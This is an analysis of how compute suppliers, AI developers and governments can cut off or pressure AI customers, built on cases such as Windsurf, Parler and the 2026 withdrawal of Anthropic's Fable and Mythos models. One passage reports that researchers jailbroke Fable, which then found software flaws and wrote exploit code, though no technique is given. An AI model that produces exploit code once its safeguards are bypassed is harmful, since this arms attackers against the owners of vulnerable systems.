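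Customers who leave Anthropic during an interruption might not come back. A programmer who hits a usage limit on Claude can switch to an OpenAI model the same day. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic owes its suppliers for years, while its customers can leave at any time. A short interruption might therefore hurt SpaceX more, but a long one might do more harm to Anthropic.

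Each company acts as if it could do without the other. In November a report circulated that Anthropic wouldn't extend the lease beyond the middle of 2027. The report came from a meeting between Anthropic's executives and financial analysts, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网's *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议据悉难以长久* (2026) ("Anthropic and SpaceX compute deal reportedly unlikely to last"). Musk replied that SpaceX would happily take back all the compute, but that he expected the opposite to happen. The first notice date was two months away, so both companies had a reason to appear unconcerned.

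So far, SpaceX's power over Anthropic seems to have shown up mostly in the price. Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly to the expensive short-term compute and to $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. The price reflects more than power, though, since a provider that can lose a customer at 90 days' notice would normally charge more. There is no public sign that Anthropic has changed a model or a safety policy to please Musk. Musk's own tone changed more, and by July he was promising not to sabotage Anthropic, according to Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026) ("Elon Musk changes his tone towards Anthropic").

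### Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic also rents compute from other providers. By November it had committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft (Sean, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, 2026). Its total purchase and lease obligations came to $900.9 billion, with some running to 2045 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

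Anthropic owes the three clouds the $276 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. That weakens any threat to take its business elsewhere, because it would have to pay for both the unused capacity and its replacement. But Anthropic pays only as the providers deliver the capacity, so Amazon would risk up to $110 billion in future sales if it stopped delivering. Suddenly ending one of these long contracts would be expensive for both sides, unlike ending the SpaceX lease, which would cost either side little.

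Spreading its work over several suppliers protects Anthropic against any one of them. It gives less protection against a shortage that affects all of them, or a government that orders them all to stop.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft could also put pressure on Anthropic without cutting it off. Anthropic is growing so fast that it needs more chips every quarter, so a supplier can hurt it by delivering late or offering the next batch to someone else. Anthropic warned investors that its main suppliers sell competing AI products and may "prioritize their own compute needs". Google is the clearest example, because it is renting chips from SpaceX while supplying its own chips to Anthropic. If Google runs short of chips, it will have to choose between its Gemini models and Anthropic's Claude.

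A deliberate delay is much harder to recognise than a cut-off. When a supplier says that the electrical transformers haven't arrived, the customer can't easily tell whether this is true. The supplier doesn't have to make a threat or explain itself to other customers. But delay is a clumsy way to change a customer's conduct, because the customer may never realise that the supplier wants it to change.

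Anthropic also warned that suppliers may "gain insight" into its business and use it to compete. These suppliers can see roughly how much computing it buys and when its needs jump, so they might infer that it has started training a new model.

Anthropic is setting up Anthropic Direct to depend less on the big cloud providers. Under this plan, it leases chips in dedicated data centres that partners find, power and manage. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years. Anthropic should get more say over these machines than it has in a shared cloud, but it will still be renting them. Some of the companies it rents from rely on borrowed money, and Anthropic told investors in November that its capacity could arrive late, or never, if that money became scarce.

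### When the landlord is also a shareholder

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested heavily in Anthropic. Zinner (2026) notes in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that some of the companies Anthropic pays for compute are also its shareholders and lenders.

The strategic partners who invested in Anthropic own large stakes in the company, but mainly through a class of shares without voting rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust chooses most of the directors, and the founders will hold a majority of the votes on most other matters.

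Amazon's investment in Anthropic probably makes a cut-off less likely. Amazon put in $8.0 billion between 2023 and 2025, in notes that convert into non-voting shares, and it would badly damage that investment if it shut down the machines Anthropic rents. SpaceX isn't among the big investors that Forlini lists, and seems to have only the rent to lose.

But a cloud provider that invests in a customer can withhold money as well as compute. Amazon has agreed to lend to Anthropic under a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon reaches milestones in delivering compute. Amazon also has an option to invest up to $5.0 billion more. If Amazon fell behind on delivery for any reason, Anthropic could be short of chips and credit at the same time, which would make it harder to pay for replacements.

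### OpenAI's move away from a single supplier

OpenAI relied for years on a single cloud provider, an arrangement Anthropic has tried to avoid. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive provider. Leaving would have taken OpenAI a very long time, because exclusivity kept it from building up a second supplier and it had tuned its systems for Microsoft's machines.

OpenAI loosened its exclusive cloud arrangement with Microsoft in stages. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up exclusivity in return for a right of first refusal, which let it offer to supply any new capacity before OpenAI went elsewhere. Microsoft gave up that right too in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised and agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Within a week OpenAI had signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. It had already made deals with Oracle, CoreWeave and Google.

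The October terms still required OpenAI to use Azure to run the service that lets other companies build on its models. Microsoft also kept a stake of about 27%. OpenAI had gained alternatives to Microsoft for much of its work, but in exchange it had made a huge new commitment to Microsoft, even though it was trying to rely on the company less.

OpenAI could bargain for a second supplier partly because it wanted more chips than any one company was keen to provide. A developer that needed fewer chips would have had less reason to ask for a second supplier, and Microsoft would have had less reason to agree.

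In November 2023, while Microsoft was still OpenAI's exclusive supplier, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a crisis that might have led to a cut-off. Microsoft had promised OpenAI about $13 billion by then, much of it reportedly as credit to spend on Azure. Forbes reported that some investors hoped Microsoft would withhold the credit until the board took Altman back.

There is no evidence that Microsoft threatened to cut off OpenAI's compute when the board fired Sam Altman. It offered jobs to Altman and to any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 threatened to accept. The board reinstated Altman within five days. Microsoft's offer was believable partly because it had enough chips for all those people to work with, and rights to use OpenAI's technology. A compute owner with no AI business of its own could have threatened to cut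 off OpenAI's compute, but it could hardly have offered the staff a way to continue their work elsewhere.

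## Can businesses and agencies that use AI models be cut off from them?

Most organisations that use AI own neither the model nor the machines it runs on. These organisations, called AI deployers, include a bank whose programmers write code with Anthropic's Claude and an army unit that translates phone calls with a rented model. They depend on several companies, and any one of them, or a government, can stop the service. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models from all customers worldwide within about five hours of receiving a letter from the US Commerce Department.

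### Who stands between a user and a model

Anthropic owns Claude and decides who may use it. It runs Claude mostly on machines it rents from compute owners such as Amazon and Google. A bank can buy access from Anthropic directly or through a cloud marketplace, where a cloud provider sells other companies' models alongside its own. Some users get Claude indirectly, through a coding tool or office assistant they buy from a company that buys access to Claude.

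A compute owner can take back the machines a developer uses, but this hurts all of the developer's users, and the owner can't easily target just one of them, such as a bank. A marketplace can close one customer's account, much as Microsoft disabled AI services for Unit 8200. The developer can refuse a single customer or withdraw a model from everyone.

One company often fills several of these roles. Google makes the Gemini models, runs them in its own data centres and sells them through its own cloud. Amazon invests in Anthropic, rents computing capacity to it and also sells Claude, while SpaceX both rents capacity to Anthropic and competes with it. A bank that buys Claude through both AWS and Google Cloud can keep using it if either provider cuts the bank off, but it still depends on Anthropic.

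### Windsurf loses Claude

Windsurf makes a coding tool, and Claude was among the models it recommended to users. In early June 2025, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice before ending nearly all the capacity it sold the company directly for three Claude models, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay.

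Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude just after news leaked that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for a reported $3 billion. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also said Anthropic was short of computing capacity. Windsurf also competed with Anthropic's own coding tool.

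Windsurf bought as much Claude capacity as it could from other companies that hosted the models. It kept offering Claude to paying users but warned them of possible shortages. Free and trial users lost direct access, though they could still use Claude with their own Anthropic API key. Windsurf also cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to encourage people to use it.

By 16 July, about six weeks later, Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model. By then OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf, which had been Anthropic's main objection, had fallen through, and Cognition, another maker of coding tools, had bought the company. There is no sign that losing Claude caused the OpenAI deal to fail.

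Before the cut-off, Anthropic had already denied Windsurf direct access to Claude 4 when the model launched in May 2025, while giving that access to rival coding tools, The American Bazaar reported. A provider can refuse a customer its next model without notice, and possibly without breaking a contract. This can hurt a coding tool almost as much as a cut-off, because programmers want the newest model within days.

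### A ban based on ownership

On 4 September 2025, Anthropic barred companies from its services if they are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in regions it doesn't serve, such as China. The rule applies wherever the customer operates. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that a government like China's can compel such companies to share data or help its intelligence services. Anthropic also feared they would use Claude's answers to train competing models, a practice called distillation.

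The Decoder reported that the rule took effect immediately, so these customers had even less notice than Windsurf. The rule could cost Anthropic hundreds of millions in revenue, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025).

Nobody seems to have published an account of what the banned customers did next. They could have switched to another major American developer, since no other had such a rule, or to a Chinese one. Some may also have evaded the ban, which Anthropic introduced because Chinese companies had been using subsidiaries abroad to get round an earlier regional ban.

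A Chinese-owned games studio in Singapore could regain access only by changing its owners, even if its use of Claude was harmless. Like the sanctions on Russian companies, the rule could cut off customers but gave Anthropic no leverage over what they did.

### A licence in all but name

By October 2026, the US government was in effect deciding when American companies could release their strongest models. In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls this a "de facto" licensing system. He points out that the administration hasn't published its rules, so outsiders don't know which models they cover or whether a developer may share a covered model with a foreign government.

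The United States officially has no licensing requirement for AI models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary process for developers to work with the government on new models, and said expressly that it did not create mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic.

On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners who defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way to get past some of Fable's safeguards. Fable identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of the flaws.

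The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, as saying that it made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that weaker models could find them too. It later tested this and named the models that could, including one from OpenAI and one that anyone could download.

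The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

The letter's legal basis was uncertain. Commerce can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, and has often done so to block sales of chip technology to China. But someone who uses Fable from Toronto never receives a copy of the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers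 the counterargument that users could copy a model's abilities through distillation, and finds that existing rules don't favour it.

Anthropic complied. One of its customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. Commerce dropped the controls a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on whether it could impose them.

### Nineteen days without Fable

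That Friday evening, the programmer Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. Fable stopped answering at 9:59 p.m., 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived (Willison 2026). He received an error message with instructions to use Claude Opus 4.8.

The withdrawal did limited damage to most customers because Anthropic's older models kept working, so a company could change one line in its program and carry on with a slightly weaker model. Fable had also been on sale for only three days, so probably few businesses had built much around it. A similar order against a model that customers had used for a year would do far more damage.

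Security teams lost more than most, because no other model matched Mythos at finding flaws. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given more than 150 organisations access to it earlier that month. More than 100 technology executives wrote to the administration that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders".

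Allied countries also lost access. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, quotes a British MP who said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). NATO also lost access. The article is inconsistent about whether the EU's cybersecurity agency lost Mythos or was still negotiating to get it.

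Some programmers turned to downloadable Chinese models. Kilo's *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos* reports that one of them, MiniMax M3, became the third most popular model among Kilo's users on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Kilo sells a coding tool that works with these models. Its ranking doesn't show how many of those users had left Fable, and there seems to be no wider count of what customers switched to.

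On 26 June, Commerce let a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. People who bought it through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft waited a little longer. Buying from two marketplaces would not have helped a customer at any point, because Anthropic had withdrawn the models from all of them.

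### What Washington got

Anthropic's conduct changed while its models were offline. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing capacity for their research. Some of this cooperation had begun earlier, but if Sacks's account is right, Anthropic refused to fix the problem before the cut-off, then fixed it within three weeks of it.

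This is stronger evidence of leverage than anything a cloud provider achieved in the earlier cases. Here, though, the government successfully pressured the developer, and the hospitals and companies that lost access to Fable had nothing they could concede to get it back.

The action against Anthropic probably influenced OpenAI too. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it released the model widely only after the administration approved in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that the action against Anthropic is an implicit threat to every developer. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step and said it was working with the government towards a repeatable process. OpenAI may have been sincere, but it had just seen a rival lose its best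 product and would have had good reason to agree even if it wasn't.

The administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing new models in early August and kept it secret. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by Protect Democracy to obtain information about the framework. Cutting off access also caused diplomatic damage. According to Info-Tech Research Group, President Macron warned that nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment.

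### When the customer punishes the developer

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic fell out with a customer, the US Department of War (the Pentagon). The two had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept a similar term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The following week, Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a "significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*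 (2026).

Hegseth wanted roughly the freedom that the Nimbus contract gave Israel. Israel secured it before signing, whereas the Pentagon asked after signing, when a buyer usually has less bargaining power. But the Pentagon could punish its supplier in a way that ordinary customers can't.

Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had relied on two different laws:

- **San Francisco.** Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March and ruled it unlawful in August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, and wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. She also noted that officials had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a danger.
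- **Washington, D.C.** A federal appeals court refused in April to pause the other designation. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one, and the majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a security risk.

Both rulings can stand because they concern separate laws. After the second ruling, Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Unless another court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it on defence work.

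Some contractors may restrict their use of AI models more than they must. The government's lawyers told Judge Lin that the designation before her would not stop a contractor from using Claude on other work. But after the September ruling, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, written by lawyers in Law360, suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk. Microsoft's lawyers faced a similar choice over sanctions, and for them too caution carried less risk than a mistake.

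Neither side got what it wanted. Anthropic's conditions didn't bind the Pentagon for long, since OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems the day after the government moved against Anthropic. But the 180-day limit suggests that officials expected some systems to take months to convert. Anthropic has not publicly given up either prohibition.

The simple model offers an explanation for why Anthropic held out against the Pentagon but gave ground to Commerce. The Pentagon contract was worth little more than 1% of Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and Hegseth demanded that it abandon two publicly stated principles. In the June dispute with Commerce, Anthropic stood to lose its best models everywhere, and it could get them back by improving its filter and cooperating more closely on testing, which it already favoured.

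### Can downloadable models replace the ones that disappear?

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone with suitable machines can then run a copy. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. If a hospital has a copy on its own server, neither the developer nor a marketplace can revoke it.

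The best downloadable models are some months behind the best closed ones, and most of them are Chinese. For many businesses the lag matters little, because a model six months behind is close to the best in the world half a year ago, which was good enough for a great deal of office work and programming. According to Anthropic's own tests, Kimi K2.7, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could even find the software flaws that led to Fable's withdrawal. But a bank hunting for flaws that only Mythos could find would have had no adequate substitute.

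Running the model is harder than downloading it. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up 1 terabyte. An office connection of 1 gigabit per second could download it in about 2.2 hours. To run it, the office would need enough fast memory to hold all of it at once. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so eight of them, with about 1.1 terabytes in total, would hold the model with little room left for users' requests. A server like that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a business with thousands of busy users would need several.

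Most deployers will therefore rent computing power, so a compute owner can still cut them off. They are better off with an open model than a closed one, though, because many hosts can offer it. Soon after Fable disappeared, at least three companies besides its developer were hosting MiniMax M3. A customer dropped by one host can send its requests to another and get much the same answers, so it would lose access to the model only if many hosts refused it.

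A government could still restrict the companies that host the models. The United States and China together control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to an estimate by the research firm Epoch AI that Nolan cites. The US government might forbid American hosts to serve a foreign customer or to run a Chinese model. A European ministry with its own machines could ignore such an order. If it didn't trust a Chinese model, it could choose one from the French company Mistral, though Mistral's models lag behind the leading American ones.

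Spare computing capacity may be the tighter limit. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers could fall back on its older models, so hosts of downloadable models didn't have to serve them all. If a government ordered a leading developer to stop serving all its models, millions of users would look for replacements in the same week, when AI chips are already scarce. A company that has tested a downloadable model as a backup but hasn't reserved machines might have nowhere to run it.

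## How much can so few cases prove?

Nine of the cut-offs left a full enough record to compare on the same four questions.

| Cut-off | Who decided | What the customer lost | Exit time | Change of conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe users in Venezuela, 2019 | Adobe, reading US sanctions broadly | Little, because Adobe reversed its plan | Not tested | Nobody asked for one |
| Parler, 2021 | Amazon | All its servers | 35 days | Stricter moderation, which Apple also demanded |
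| Amsterdam Trade Bank, 2022 | Microsoft and Amazon, after US sanctions | Systems and records | Never recovered | Nobody asked for one |
| Russian companies, 2022–24 | Providers for new customers, then the EU for existing ones | Business and design software | From no time to several years | Nobody asked for one |
| ICC prosecutor, 2025 | Disputed, after US sanctions | Email account | Short | The court carried on |
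| Windsurf, 2025 | Anthropic | Most direct access to Claude | Partly replaced at once, about six weeks for the rest | None known |
| Nayara Energy, 2025 | Microsoft, apparently for fear of EU sanctions | Email and office software | Days | Nobody asked for one |
| Unit 8200, 2025 | Microsoft | Some storage and AI tools | Almost none for storage, unknown for the tools | None known |
| Anthropic's customers, 2026 | US Commerce Department | Two most advanced models | Minutes for most, 19 days for Fable itself | None asked of customers, but Anthropic improved its filter |

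The time customers took to recover follows a fairly clear pattern. It was days when another supplier sold much the same thing, as with email and storage, weeks when many suppliers refused at once, and up to years when the software had no good substitute.

We can learn much less about leverage from the last column, because most of the cases don't test it. A case tests leverage only if the provider demands something the customer can do and the customer believes that doing it would save the service. In the sanctions cases, no provider offered to continue service in return for something the customer could do. That leaves Parler, Unit 8200 and Windsurf, and all three are poor tests. Amazon had stopped bargaining by the time Parler made its concessions. Unit 8200 had moved its data before Microsoft acted. Nobody has reported that Anthropic offered to restore Windsurf's capacity if Windsurf called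 off its sale to OpenAI.

The cases also aren't independent. Microsoft was a provider in five of the nine, so some patterns that seem common to cloud providers may just be the usual practice of Microsoft's lawyers.

### The threats that worked

When a customer gives in to an emailed threat, the provider doesn't have to cut it off, and neither side has much reason to tell a reporter. Suppose a provider threatens 100 customers, 90 give in and it removes the other 10. Newspapers might report a few of the removals, and their readers would conclude that threats never work, even though most of these did.

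Scholars of economic sanctions have argued about this problem for decades. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, reasoned that a country that would rather concede than suffer sanctions will concede before they start. Most successes should therefore come at the threat stage, which studies of imposed sanctions leave out.

*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) provides the data to check this. It covers 1,412 cases in which a government threatened or imposed sanctions, 567 of which never went beyond a threat. If a negotiated settlement counts as a success, 576 cases succeeded, 262 of them before anyone imposed sanctions.

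A researcher who studied only imposed sanctions would therefore miss 45% of the successes but would find nearly the same success rate. If cases with no known outcome count as failures, the rate is 37% for imposed sanctions (314 of 845) and 41% for all cases. So the visible record can omit many successes without being badly misleading about how often pressure works.

The same may not hold for cloud providers. Morgan and colleagues found their cases by searching newspapers and news digests, which works because governments often threaten each other in public. Providers usually write to customers privately, so the share of cases that stay hidden is probably larger.

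### Looking for quiet pressure

Two threats from 2018 are known because the customers published the letters. One is Microsoft's 48-hour warning to Gab about two antisemitic posts. Gab put the letter on Twitter and predicted that the site would "go down for weeks/months", but the user who wrote the posts deleted them the same day, GeekWire (2018) reported. He called the removal "a violation of our rights as Americans", according to *Microsoft Demands Violent Threats Be Removed from Gab.ai. Neo-Nazi Complies* (Fleishman, 2018).

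Microsoft had also offered Gab more than 48 hours if it preferred to move to another host, which weakened the threat. Gab soon announced that it was looking for investors to help it build its own infrastructure, so the threat may have got two posts deleted but also made Gab want to leave.

The other letter went to Signal, an encrypted messaging app that Egypt, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were blocking. Signal got around the block with domain fronting, which disguised its traffic as visits to google.com, so a government that wanted to stop Signal would have had to block Google too. Google gave 30 days' notice of technical changes that would end this, and Signal turned to Amazon's network, planning to disguise its traffic as visits to a shopping site that Amazon owned.

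Amazon then threatened to suspend Signal's use of its content delivery service immediately if Signal went ahead. moxie0 (2018) published the email on Signal's website in *A letter from Amazon* and concluded that the technique was now "largely non-viable" in those countries. Within days, Amazon had also announced changes meant to make domain fronting impossible for everybody on that service, so Signal would have had to stop even if it had been willing to lose its account. The case therefore doesn't show that the threat alone changed Signal's conduct, because Amazon could also stop the practice by redesigning the service.

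Gab and Signal both had a public cause to defend. A games company that received a similar letter would probably fix the problem and say nothing.

Few providers publish figures that would reveal such cases, but Cloudflare's *Transparency Report H2 2025* includes some. When Cloudflare accepts a government's demand to remove illegal content that it hosts, it first notifies the customer, then blocks the site in that country if the customer does nothing. In 2025 this process led to action on 12 domains. Customers dealt with 4 themselves, and Cloudflare blocked the other 8. This is evidence that some customers comply after a warning, but the sample is tiny and covers only illegal content that governments wanted removed.

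Parler may have faced private pressure from SkySilk, the host that brought it back online. WHYY's *After weeks of being offline, Parler finds a new web host* reports that SkySilk's chief executive wouldn't discuss the company's conditions for doing business with Parler. If SkySilk required stricter moderation, then a host other than Amazon changed Parler's conduct.

Some customers may give way before anyone threatens them. Mangini (2024), in *How effective is trade conditionality?*, found that countries changed their policies to manage the risk of losing access to a trade preference programme. An acceptable use policy could work similarly. A start-up might read Amazon's policy and decide not to build a feature that would break it. Because no cut-off happened, a study of cut-offs would not include this case.

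### Customers that nobody threatened

Famous cases also give a distorted idea of how willing providers are to act. In the second half of 2025, Cloudflare used automated tools to end its storage service for 59,843 accounts linked to reports of copyright infringement. In all of 2025, it recorded no "voluntary terminations", its separate category for cutting off sites whose users intentionally harm others. The typical cut-off is evidently an automated closure of a little-known account, and a decision like Amazon's to cut off Parler is extremely rare.

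A provider can cut off a customer by mistake. In 2026 the cloud hosting company Railway blamed Google Cloud for "incorrectly placing our account in a suspended status", which caused a major outage, according to Hale (2026), in *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning*. This is good evidence that a provider can stop a large customer without warning, but not of leverage, because by Railway's description Google wanted nothing from it.

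Providers have also turned down requests to cut customers off. Ukraine's digital minister asked Amazon to leave Russia, but Amazon kept its existing customers there. Amazon workers demanded that AWS remove Palantir, a data analysis company that worked with American immigration authorities. They argued that Amazon had dropped WikiLeaks for less serious reasons. According to the headline of BuzzFeed News' *Amazon Said The Government Should Decide Whether It Can Sell Tech*, Amazon left the question to the government.

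The digital rights group EFF wrote to Amazon and Google in late 2024 about their Nimbus contract with Israel. By EFF's account, Amazon never replied, while Google kept promising an answer but took no meaningful action over the next year and a half. In February 2026, more than 900 Google employees petitioned the company to end its contracts with two American immigration agencies, and Google declined to comment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Employees Call on Company to End ICE, CBP Contracts* (2026).

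All of these requests except Ukraine's, which covered a whole country's business, concerned governments or companies that worked for them. That fits the prediction that providers are least willing to threaten large customers in good standing. Microsoft's restriction on Unit 8200 looks like the exception. Berger notes that Israeli reporters called it the first time a major American technology company had openly imposed sanctions on Israel.

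Most smaller complaints also fail. In 2025, Cloudflare received 332 reports of threats on content it hosted, and it or its customers acted on 13 of them, about 4%. Many of the other reports were probably incomplete or invalid, so these figures don't show how often Cloudflare refused on principle.

The two kinds of missing case don't cancel out, because they bias different estimates. Leaving out hidden threats makes pressure look less effective than it is once a provider applies it. Declined requests get less attention than removals, so providers look more eager to apply pressure than they are. In the simple model, the first error affects the estimate of how much a customer will concede to a given threat, and the second affects the estimate of *p*, the chance that the provider would carry out a threat.

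### What a quick move elsewhere proves

Suppose a customer loses its provider and is running again elsewhere within a few weeks, behaving exactly as before. This is only weak evidence that the provider had no leverage over customers like this one. Bayes's rule, a formula for how far evidence should change a belief, can show how weak it is. All the numbers here are assumptions.

Take two hypotheses. Either owners can direct their customers, or owners can only refuse them. Start by giving each a 50% chance. If owners can only refuse, a customer that has lost its service will usually move and carry on, say 80% of the time. If owners can direct customers, most customers give in before any removal, so the ones that do get removed are mostly stubborn or confident that they can find another host. They too will often move quickly, say 60% of the time. The chance that owners can direct customers is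 then

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 43%.

One quick move has lowered it from 50% to 43%. Three such cases, if they were independent, would lower it to 30%.

Now suppose that a provider makes a specific demand, nobody else is asking for the same thing, and the customer documents that it changed its conduct to keep the service. Assume that this would happen in 40% of disputes if owners can direct customers, but in only 5% if they can't. Starting again from 50%, the chance that they can is

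(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 89%.

It would take more than seven quick moves to cancel one such case.

A sceptic could argue that the 60% is too high, because if owners could direct customers, even the stubborn ones would come back and give in. A quick move should then happen perhaps 20% of the time, and a single quick move would lower the chance that owners can direct customers from 50% to 20%. So quick moves are weak evidence only if the selection argument is right that the customers a provider removes are unusual.

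Parler's stricter moderation is weaker evidence, because Apple's demands made a change likely even if Amazon had no leverage. Raising the 5% to 30% gives 57%, barely more than the starting point.

Apple's influence is much easier to establish. Parler's interim chief executive said that anything missing from the iPhone app would "remain accessible through our web-based and Android versions" (Lyons, 2021, *Parler returns to Apple App Store with some content excluded*). The change applied only where Apple had control, and it's hard to think of another explanation for that.

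The two posts deleted from Gab are also fairly strong evidence that owners can direct customers, because they disappeared within a day of a specific demand. But directing customers could mean anything from getting a post deleted to making a company abandon its business, and the Gab case supports only the modest end of that range.

### Would AI companies be easier to push?

The Commerce Department's success with Anthropic is the only case with both a clear threat and a clear change of conduct. Although it involved AI, it is a poor guide to what a compute owner could do, because Anthropic can rent chips from another company but has no alternative to the US government. Applying the cases to compute owners requires working out what would make their leverage over AI companies greater or smaller than Amazon's was over Parler.

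Scarce chips should increase compute owners' power, and this claim has the best support. Anthropic has paid heavily for capacity at short notice and would struggle to replace SpaceX's machines in 90 days. This is evidence that leaving a provider takes a long time and that replacement capacity is expensive. There is no public evidence yet that any AI developer has changed a model or a policy because a compute owner told it to.

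Dependence on AI for essential work should also increase providers' leverage, since each day without service would cost customers more. The evidence for this is indirect. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes a Microsoft outage in November that hit police departments, schools, governments and OpenAI. It also cites an estimate by the software company New Relic that a serious outage costs a business $1.85 million an hour on average, or about $44 million a day. But that estimate covers computer systems in general, and losing a particular AI model can be far cheaper than losing a cloud. When Fable disappeared in June 2026, most customers could switch to an older model in minutes.

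Compute owners would have the most leverage if they refused a customer together. No reported case shows them doing this to an AI developer, and even Parler's suppliers may not have coordinated. Apple told Congress that removing Parler was "an independent decision" and that it hadn't consulted Google or Amazon, according to CBS News' *Apple To Let Parler Back On The iOS App Store*. But companies can refuse at the same time without talking to each other. In 2018, two payment companies, Gab's host and its registrar all dropped Gab, though another registrar took it on (Fortune, 2018). A leading AI developer would have fewer alternatives. If only four companies could supply enough chips, and each independently had a 50% chance of refusing, the chance that all four refused would be about 6%. If they all reacted the same way to the same scandal, it could be closer to 50%.

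The other conditions reduce a supplier's leverage. Having more suppliers clearly helps the customer, as Unit 8200 and Windsurf both found, but another supplier is useful to a large AI developer only if it has spare chips.

Long contracts, such as Anthropic's and Israel's, probably help too, but no customer has yet had to rely on one to prevent a cut-off. Google and Amazon have kept serving Israel under Nimbus, but this doesn't show that the contract prevented them from stopping, since they may never have wanted to.

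State intervention can cause a cutoff or help the customer recover from one. A Dutch court forced Microsoft to open Amsterdam Trade Bank's records, and an Indian lawsuit probably hurried the return of Nayara's email, but both customers had lost their service because of sanctions. Christakis stresses that sanctions have very rarely led to the suspension of core digital services, so there are few examples from which to predict what governments would do.

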